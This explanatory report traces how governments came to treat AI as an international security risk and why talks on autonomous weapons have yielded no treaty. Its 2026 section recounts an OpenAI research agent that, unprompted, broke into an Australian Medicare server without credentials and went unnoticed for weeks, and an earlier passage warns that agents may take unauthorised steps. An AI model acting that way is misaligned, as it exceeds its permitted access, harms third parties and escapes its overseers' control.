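# Governments' awareness of AI risks to international security, and whether it has led to binding safeguards

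## What are the security risks, and what would make a safeguard binding?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computing techniques that do work that once required human thought, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, writing a paragraph or planning a route. Armed forces use them to sift intelligence, pick out targets and guide weapons. Private companies sell general-purpose AI models that customers can use for defence or attack. Since about 2012 governments have gone from saying almost nothing about what AI means for war and peace to debating it regularly at the United Nations (UN) and elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that many of the 2025 discussions were still exploratory, with diplomats agreeing on terms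 and naming concerns more than working out what to do about them.

### Four kinds of risk

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the person who activates it does not choose the particular target. The weapon fires when its sensor readings match a profile. Between activation and attack, a street may fill with people, or a civilian truck may fit the profile, with nobody watching. Two forces using such weapons against each other could also exchange fire before either government had decided to fight. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as autonomous from the identification of an incoming missile to the launch of the interceptor. Iron Dome is a less risky example because missiles in flight are much easier to tell apart from civilians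 than fighters in a town are.

AI decision-support systems propose targets or courses of action, and an officer formally decides. If the software proposes targets faster than analysts can check them, each one gets less attention, and approval can become a habit. In the war with Hamas that began in 2023, Israel used a system called Lavender, which combined data to mark suspected members of armed groups. According to Buchan, analysts then examined the names and senior intelligence officers made the final choice. The value of this human review depends on how long the analysts had and how often they rejected a name. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, finds that deployment is now concentrated in decision support for planning, targeting and evaluating the effects of attacks, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would miss much of military AI.

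Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. AI could help to sort the sensor data or advise on a response. Leaders may have only minutes to react to a warning, which leaves little time to discover a software error. The standard example of a false warning predates modern AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it odd that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few and reported a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

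Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can lower the skill an attacker needs by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, or by guiding an untrained person through laboratory work on a pathogen. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American developer, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Even without an attacker, a model working as an agent with a goal and network access may take steps its operators never authorised, and they may fail to notice or stop it. Companies build these models, mostly for civilian customers, so rules for armies do not apply to the people who make the important choices.

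### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the treaty and customary law on conduct in armed conflict, applies to weapons that contain AI as it does to any others. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. All three rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and they also bind states outside the protocol as customary law.

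These rules depend on someone's judgement at a particular moment. When Australia ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide based on their assessment of the information available to them at the time. Algeria, Austria and Belgium made similar declarations. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, lists all of these in its treaty database. If the information is a score from a targeting system, a commander may act lawfully on a score that is wrong. The legal question then concerns whoever judged the system reliable enough to use. Canada also declared that the protocol's new rules do not regulate nuclear weapons at all, and on that reading they do little to restrict AI in nuclear command.

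Article 36 of the protocol covers the earlier judgement by requiring a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan argues that systems like Lavender are means of warfare because they feed directly into targeting, and that states must therefore review them. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might never review software that only proposes targets.

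The United States is not bound by Article 36. Additional Protocol I, which contains the article, had 175 parties by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it without ratifying, and Israel, India and Türkiye never signed. Russia is a party, and China has been one since 1983, according to the United Nations list. The United States reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy but has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel also reviews its weapons without accepting a legal duty to do it.

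Even among the parties, few appear to comply. Buchan cites a 2019 count in which fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Governments keep most reviews secret, so the true number could be higher, but outsiders cannot judge how good the reviews are. AI makes weapons harder to review because developers cannot always explain why a neural network classifies things as it does, and a system that keeps learning may behave differently after reviewers have approved it. Buchan would require a new review whenever a weapon changes materially or the state's legal obligations change, but not continuous review, whereas Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

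### From speech to treaty

Some governments think the existing rules are enough. Those that want more can choose among instruments with very different legal force, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Whom it obliges | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody, as a rule | Embarrassment at most |
| UN General Assembly resolution | UN officials and bodies that receive a task; for states it is a recommendation | Criticism from other governments |
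| Political commitment | Governments that endorse it, but not in law | Loss of trust |
| Military directive | The issuing government's own forces and officials | Internal discipline |
| Statute | People, companies and often public bodies within the state's jurisdiction | Whatever penalties the legislature has provided |
| Treaty | States that have consented to it | A breach of international law, which other parties can invoke |

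The lower rows have exceptions. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding because France had intended to be bound by them. Governments rarely make statements with that intention. General Assembly resolutions can also create obligations inside the UN. A 2024 resolution on military AI required the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but it did not require any army to change anything. The phrase "politically binding" can mislead newcomers because Bruun and colleagues, like diplomats, use it to mean a public promise without a legal duty behind it.

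A strict directive can still be fragile, because the ministry that issued it can amend or withdraw it. American weapons reviews have this weakness to the extent that they rest on policy. Officials cannot amend or withdraw a statute themselves, though a legislature can repeal it. A treaty is harder still to change because no party can rewrite it alone, although many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. But a treaty does not always restrain behaviour more than a statute does. A company facing large fines at home may change its behaviour more than an army whose government has signed a treaty without inspectors.

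### Four tests for a safeguard

Four questions help to separate instruments that restrain somebody from those that only sound as if they do.

1. Does the instrument have legal force? A breach has to be a breach of law. A directive passes only in part: soldiers must obey it, but the ministry above them can change it.
2. Does it impose a concrete duty? Somebody must have to do, or stop doing, a thing specific enough for an outsider to recognise a failure. A deadline for submitting a report qualifies. A call for responsible use does not.
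3. Does it cover the states or firms that matter most? For weapons these are above all the United States, China and Russia, along with other states that build or use the systems in question. For nuclear command they are the nine nuclear-armed states. For frontier models they are the few companies able to train them, most of them American or Chinese, and the makers of the chips they need.
4. Can anyone check compliance or enforce it? Verification is the means by which one party can find out whether another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement adds a cost for breaking it, through a court, a regulator or other states.

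Whether an instrument is binding depends on its legal force. A political commitment may be useful and last for decades, but governments can drop it without breaking the law. The other three questions concern how much a binding instrument would achieve. A treaty can be legally binding and still change almost nothing if the states that joined it never wanted the weapon it covers.

### A worked example: the ban on blinding lasers

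The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. Protocol IV, adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995, concerns lasers built to blind people. It is a good test case, partly because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants states to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons under the same convention.

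*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an inside account of the talks by a lawyer for the ICRC, which had campaigned for the ban. In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation that opposed having a protocol. Human Rights Watch then published a report on American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. Three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon backed a ban, and its policy supplied much of the ban's wording.

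The protocol has legal force. It took effect on 30 July 1998, and a party that violates it breaks international law.

The protocol imposes a concrete but narrow duty. States may not use, or transfer to anyone, laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Delegates argued over the word "specifically", which France took to mean "exclusively". At the ICRC's urging, they spelled out that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions, so that a maker could not escape it by adding a second use. For other lasers, such as range-finders, states must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people, but incidental blinding is not a violation. The protocol does not ban developing, producing or stockpiling blinding laser weapons.

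The blinding-laser protocol has very good coverage, with 111 parties listed in the UN treaty record, *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, including China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel. The United States joined in January 2009, more than thirteen years after the conference. South Korea belongs to the CCW but has not accepted this protocol. Iran and North Korea are outside the convention, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

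The protocol does little to check compliance, and the negotiators knew it. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Austria proposed an article under which parties would consult each other about compliance problems, but it was dropped, mainly for lack of time. In 2006 the parties added a compliance mechanism for the whole convention. UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism* describes a system of consultation, national reports and a pool of experts who help on request. It has no inspectors. Enforcement grew slightly in 2017, when an amendment to the statute of the International Criminal Court added the use of blinding lasers to its list of war crimes, but the United States, Russia and China do not belong to the court.

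The early signs were still encouraging. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre, and the Chinese manufacturer Norinco appeared to have taken a similar device off the market. But Doswald-Beck was writing within a year of the conference, and without inspections it is hard to know how well the pattern held. Armies also gave up little under the ban, because few had the weapon and the protocol let them keep the lasers they relied on to find ranges and mark targets. They would probably lose more by giving up autonomy, because much of the software that could select a human target also helps to navigate a drone or stop a missile.

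## How did governments come to see AI as a security risk?

A Human Rights Watch report helped turn the Pentagon against blinding lasers in 1995. The group tried the same approach with autonomous weapons on 19 November 2012, when it published *Losing Humanity*, written with a Harvard Law School clinic. *Losing Humanity* argued that weapons able to choose their own targets would be unable to comply with the law of war, and that governments should ban them before anyone built them. Two days later, before any intergovernmental body had debated the subject, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

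Over the next fourteen years, official concern spread from these weapons to the rivalry between great powers, then to frontier models, and in 2026 to things AI systems had actually done, with different people driving each shift.

### Campaigners and killer robots, 2012 to 2017

In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council), had already asked for an expert group on robotic weapons, but his warning got little attention. His successor, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, discussed the subject at length. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" and used the same definition that the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch were already using.

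Heyns thought some autonomous weapons might be able to obey the law in certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. But he worried that nobody would be legally responsible for an unlawful killing. He also asked whether a machine should ever decide who dies. If not, he argued, technical competence could not justify letting it do so. He took little reassurance from giving a human supervisor a veto, because the machine might decide in nanoseconds, using data the supervisor could not see. Governments able to build these weapons said they had no plans to use them, but armed forces had flown both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance before arming them. Heyns warned that once a weapon exists, the interests invested in it make it hard to control.

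He therefore asked every state for a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using the weapons until governments had agreed on a framework. He also wanted a high-level panel to report within a year.

The Human Rights Council debated his findings in Geneva on 30 May 2013. This was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the campaign group Article 36. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) includes transcripts of the speeches. Two dozen states spoke about the weapons, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and none questioned why the subject was up for discussion. Pakistan wanted a ban, Sierra Leone and Cuba supported the moratorium, and only Britain openly opposed a ban. Brazil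 and France suggested taking the issue to the CCW, where talks began in 2014.

Mary Wareham's account of the influence of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is specific, but it warrants some caution because she coordinated the campaign. She reports that campaign members gave Heyns material while he was writing, and that Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats from 13 countries in April. She also reports that campaigners in 14 countries wrote to their governments, and that representatives of 26 states attended a campaign briefing two days before the debate.

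In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued that whether a cause gets this far depends in large part on a few organisations at the centre of each advocacy network, such as Human Rights Watch or the ICRC. Governments, donors and smaller groups look to them to learn which problems are serious, so a problem they pass over tends to go unnoticed, however grave it is. They choose causes partly on merit and partly on their ties to whoever is proposing the cause and to the organisations they would have to work with. One of her cases was autonomous weapons, which a small group of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had been warning about since 2009 without much effect.

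Alston and Heyns provide a rough test of Carpenter's theory. They held the same office and asked for much the same expert body, but only Heyns got a debate among governments. Human Rights Watch had taken up the cause in between, which fits the theory well. But Heyns had evidently chosen his subject without waiting for the campaign, since he thanked New York University for hosting an expert consultation in October 2012, the month before *Losing Humanity* appeared. American drone strikes had also made remote killing a political issue by then. It seems most likely that Human Rights Watch helped Heyns get governments' attention but didn't give him the idea.

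In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They argued that if one major power developed such weapons, others would follow. They also warned that autonomous weapons, which unlike nuclear ones need no rare materials, would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators.

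CCW states had already met twice to discuss autonomous weapons before the letter appeared. The letter probably made the weapons harder to dismiss as science fiction. In December 2016 those states agreed to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, and in August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote to encourage its work.

### A contest between great powers, 2018 to 2022

While diplomats in Geneva discussed what AI weapons might do to civilians, their governments were starting to worry about who would have the best AI. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and called AI a new focus of international competition. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Dozens of governments published national AI strategies over the following years. Most concentrated on research and jobs,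 but officials in Washington and Beijing also tied AI to military strength.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created in 2018, gave the fullest statement of this view. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, and federal spending on non-defence AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they thought that nobody could verify it and that Russia and China would probably not comply.

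The commissioners also feared that automated forces might escalate a crisis faster than leaders could stop it. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. But they mainly feared falling behind. Several of them worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, companies that stood to gain from a larger government market for computing. Those ties don't make them wrong about China, but they are a reason to scrutinise the spending they recommended.

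Carpenter's theory explains little about this stage. Congress itself asked for the study, and its fear of China's progress was enough to make it take the subject seriously without persuasion from a group such as Human Rights Watch.

### Frontier models reach the Security Council, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let officials who had never thought about weapons try a powerful model for themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, but no leading developer stopped. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton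 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The executives may have signed because they believed the warning, because they wanted to influence how their own products were regulated, or for both reasons. Either way, ministers could no longer treat the warning as the opinion of people outside the industry.

Britain called the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI for 18 July 2023, when it held the Council's monthly presidency and was already planning an AI safety summit. A co-founder of Anthropic and a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the members. Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. The United States called a second meeting in December 2024. South Korea called the third, on 24 September 2025, and opened it to states outside the Council.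 South Korea counted around 80 member states and observers taking part (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told them that "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions" (UNRIC, *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, 2025).

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose legal obligations on every UN member, but it imposed none after these meetings. Bruun and colleagues note that South Korea sought an exchange of views from its debate, not a decision. The American position also reversed within a year. The United States convened the second meeting, but at the third its delegate rejected any central international control of AI.

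In the same years, military AI became a subject of its own. Until recently, multilateral discussions of it had dealt only with autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits initiatives outside the UN with much of the change. In December 2024, the General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI, focusing on uses other than autonomous weapons.

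### What governments told the Secretary-General

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which Secretary-General António Guterres published in June 2025, contains submissions from 31 of the 193 member states and one from the European Union. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states replied by the April cut-off; the United States and North Korea did not. Egypt was the only African state to reply. The year before, 73 states had replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues see the difference as a sign that governments have more developed positions on those weapons. That seems right, since states have discussed them in Geneva for a decade.

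Many of the dangers the 31 states described result from speed. AI shortens the time for decisions, so a misunderstanding or technical fault could lead to fighting before anyone has checked it, and leaders might find it easier to start using force. Several states feared an arms race or armed groups acquiring AI weapons. Others mentioned operators trusting AI too much, enemies corrupting its training data, and AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Several worried about AI in nuclear command, and Indonesia called that risk existential. The states also saw benefits, mostly better intelligence and more accurate attacks.

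Governments disagreed about what to do. Egypt wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and regulation of other autonomous weapons. It also remarked that governments claim to keep humans in control as a matter of doctrine, while some may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous. Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. It accepted that people should control AI weapons but wanted each state to decide how, and it objected to the phrase "meaningful human control", which it said had no legal bearing. South Korea, one of the most active sponsors of UN debate on military AI, nevertheless thought binding rules were premature. Iran preferred binding agreements to political ones but thought it was too early to say that existing international law fully applied to AI. It also wanted the UN to speak of "peaceful" instead of "responsible" uses.

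China asked the major powers not to seek absolute military superiority through AI and said that weapons must stay under human control, but it did not name any programme of its own that it would give up.

States even disagreed about where to hold the talks. Russia preferred the Group of Governmental Experts of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. Egypt objected that not every state belongs to the convention, and Singapore was open to a new UN working group. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated process open to all states. He also urged the nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and called machines with the power and discretion to kill people "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant".

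Some governments thought UN discussions focused too much on the dangers of AI. When the First Committee voted on a follow-up resolution in November 2025, Russia's delegate objected to exaggerating the risks and argued that the technology could make weapons more effective and errors less likely.

### The experience of 2026

Governments argued mostly from forecasts until 2026, when they could cite actual events. American forces used AI to help select targets in Iran during a war that year, and AI agents from commercial laboratories broke into real computer systems. The best-documented intrusion happened in Australia.

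OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to look into medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read some of the server's internal files and left a small test file behind.

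Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The damage appears to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive. But an American company's software had broken into a foreign government's server without anyone ordering it to. If it had targeted a defence network and been caught in the act, the defenders would have had to work out whether Washington was behind it, and OpenAI could not have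 told them promptly because it did not know either.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York on 24 September, during the UN General Assembly's annual leaders' meeting. He ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. His government plans an AI safety law for 2027. On 21 September, Australia and 21 other countries had called for global oversight of AI development, as The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) also reported. Albanese's office had known about the breach for about two days by then. The breach probably did not prompt the statement, since 22 governments rarely agree on a text in two days, but it gave Albanese a good example. In his speech to the Assembly, he said that the UN's mission could not belong "solely to the great powers", according to Global Issues' *Australia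 urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026).

The most powerful government, the United States, drew the opposite conclusion. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Donald Trump telling the same gathering that the country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI and saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

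### Three things that "awareness" can mean

Trump and Albanese were both aware of AI in the sense that each discussed it in a speech to the world. Awareness can mean at least three things: attention, stated concern, and willingness to make sacrifices. A government can give AI attention without stating concern, and can do both without being willing to make sacrifices.

Attention is the easiest to measure. One can count the meetings held, the states that spoke and the replies they sent in.

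| Occasion | States taking part |
|---|---|
| Human Rights Council debate on autonomous weapons, May 2013 | About 24 |
| Written views on autonomous weapons, 2024 | 73 |
| Written views on other military AI, by April 2025 | 31 |
| UN consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, May 2025 | 96 |
| Security Council open debate on AI, September 2025 | About 80, including observers |

The trend is upward, but the figures are not strictly comparable. The Human Rights Council was discussing other subjects in the same session, and 15 more states spoke without mentioning the weapons. A written reply also takes more work than a three-minute speech. The 31 is perhaps the most sobering number in the table, because most governments had nothing ready to send about military AI beyond autonomous weapons.

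More governments have voiced concern about AI in speeches, submissions and votes, and about a wider range of risks. In 2013, delegates asked mainly about the law and who would be held responsible for a robot's crimes. By 2025, they were also writing about nuclear command, biological weapons and poisoned data. The General Assembly has passed its resolutions on military AI by large majorities. However, public statements are a weak measure of concern, because a government can voice alarm about a weapon it has no means of building.

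Concern is harder to fake when a government has to give something up, as it does when it cancels a programme, lets inspectors in, or regulates companies that bring it revenue and military strength. Heyns's proposed moratorium was an early test, and the three states that spoke up for a moratorium or a ban had little to lose. Wareham noticed that Pakistan's written statement referred to developing countries that might not have access to the technology, a phrase its delegate left out when he spoke. This suggests that part of a ban's appeal was that it would deny the technology to others. Australia's planned law would impose real duties, but many of the leading developers it might affect are American.

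### Fear of a rival's AI

The evidence in the table does not necessarily point towards restraint. A government that fears an adversary will have better AI will naturally buy more of its own, and the adversary will see this and do the same. Heyns in 2013 and the scientists in 2015 warned of such an arms race and saw it as a reason to stop. The American commissioners of 2021 had a similar fear but asked for more money.

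There is good evidence for the sceptic's view that government statements about AI and security can reflect a wish to compete rather than concern about risk. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) discusses the American vote against the military AI resolution alongside Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance" in the technology. American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime". Emmanuel Macron wants independent audits of AI models, but at the UN in September 2026 he also acknowledged a race to build them and called for every region to develop its own models and computing power. Counting speeches that mention AI and security would treat all such statements as evidence of growing awareness.

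A government's response to AI depends on which risk it fears. Fear of losing to a rival pushes it to build faster, while fear of an accident that would hurt both sides gives rivals something to agree on even if they barely trust each other. The American commission had both fears. It wanted more money for AI because China might get ahead, and it wanted a nuclear promise from Beijing because a launch ordered by either country's faulty software would be a disaster for Americans.

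## Why have talks on autonomous weapons not produced a treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. At its review conference in November 2026, most governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the conference did not authorise them to. The immediate cause was that any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, and both Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. But the same procedure produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, once the United States had dropped its opposition, so it can't be the whole explanation. A treaty on autonomous weapons would require armies to give up more than the laser ban did, and governments still disagree about whether it would add anything to the law of war.

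### One objection is enough

The CCW's weapons restrictions are in its five protocols, not its main text. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols but can decline the others. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that chose to accept it.

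Russia has a reason to block a protocol even though it could simply decline to join, because a protocol can also affect states outside it. Its parties may stop buying or supplying the weapons it bans, and they can cite it to condemn anyone who uses them. If enough states follow a rule because they consider it law, the rule can also become customary law and bind states that never joined the protocol. A government that objects at the start avoids these effects.

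The parties to the CCW meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. Magnus Løvold covers the talks for Lex International, an advocacy group. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), he notes that many international bodies can settle even procedural disputes by majority vote, while the CCW cannot. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement.

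There is a reasonable case for negotiating by consensus. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and a treaty they had all accepted would cover most of the major armies, but such a treaty is difficult to get. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's observation that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. That is fair if one excludes the 2003 protocol, which mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions.

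### From expert meetings to a draft text

In November 2013, six months after the Human Rights Council debated Christof Heyns's report, the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held one each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The review conference of December 2016 then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Any party can take part in the group, and most of its members are diplomats and military lawyers who speak for their governments. They can discuss and recommend, but they need a mandate from the parties to negotiate a treaty.

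In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, and the parties endorsed them that November. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons, protect them from hackers and terrorists, and assess the risks while designing them. They should not describe the weapons as if they were human, or hold back peaceful uses of the technology. Under the last principle, the CCW is a suitable place for the talks. Every major military power accepted the principles, but the principles have no legal force and mostly restate existing duties, and nobody is assigned to check whether states follow them.

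Many states tried and failed to start negotiations at the next review conference, in December 2021. In July 2023, Secretary-General Guterres's policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* asked states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. The instrument would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

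The CCW's parties chose more cautious wording that November. They told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let supporters of a treaty draft text resembling one, while opponents could still insist that it would never become a treaty. According to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the group's first three-year mandate. The group had to report to the review conference at the end of 2026, though preferably it would finish a year earlier.

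The talks did not finish early. From 2024 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The parties could have discussed the statement at their annual meeting two months later, but they skipped the general debate and closed the meeting after 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these states, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership.

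### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and allow the rest under conditions. They disagree about how much to prohibit. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and on all those that target people. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, suggested a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war.

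The rolling text followed the narrower idea. Its 2024 and 2025 versions would have forbidden autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. Armies are already barred from using such weapons, so the ban would not outlaw any weapon they may now lawfully use, though writing it down could settle some arguments about what the law means.

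The conditions would constrain an army more. The drafts required "context-appropriate human judgment and control", to be achieved partly by limiting the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. They also covered legal reviews, testing and operator training. Delegates spent much of the September 2025 session arguing about what the quoted phrase meant and which weapons the text should cover, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

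By December 2025, after more than a decade of talks, governments had still not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The working definition in the 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Part of the definition's first sentence is in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Even the agreed passages of the text are provisional, "with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

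### A hard case: the drone that hunts radars

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. Israel Aerospace Industries has sold it since the 1990s, and its buyers include China, India and Türkiye. A crew launches it from a truck towards an area they have chosen, where it searches for radar signals. If a signal matches its library of enemy radars, the Harpy dives on the transmitter and explodes without anyone confirming the target first.

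The working definition seems to cover the Harpy, a drone that identifies a signal, selects a transmitter and attacks it without any action by its crew after launch. A government that wanted to keep the weapon could reply that people selected the targets when they loaded its library of signals. On that reading, the definition would exclude most weapons that search for a fixed type of target, and so most of the autonomous weapons that armies have used.

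The bans would not apply to the Harpy even if the definition covers it. The Harpy is not indiscriminate by nature, because a military radar is a lawful target with a distinctive signal. The ICRC's broader ban would probably not apply either, because the Harpy is aimed at equipment, even though the explosion may kill the radar's crew.

The remaining question is about the conditions, and the answer depends on how the crew uses the weapon. Over open sea, a commander can be fairly sure that any radar the Harpy finds will be on a warship, but in a city the enemy may have parked its radar beside a block of flats. The radar signal is the same in both places, and the Harpy cannot detect the flats. Before launch, the commander therefore has to judge whether an attack would be proportionate everywhere a radar might switch on in the following hours. The commander can judge this much better if the search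 area is small and the flight is short.

The requirement for "context-appropriate" judgment and control sets no limit in kilometres or minutes on the area a weapon may search or how long it may search. One army's lawyers could approve a six-hour search over a suburb while another's refused it, and both could claim to follow the text. The conditions would be useful because they would give officers something to think about before a launch. But they would probably fail the test of a concrete duty, because an outsider could rarely point to a clear breach.

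### Fifteen hours in September

The draft that reached the GGE's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, contained a stricter rule requiring a human to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats worked through the document for about 15 hours in a closed session with the cameras off. They removed this rule, along with requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that users consider ethics. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats that other countries had sent, and the smaller delegations struggled to keep up.
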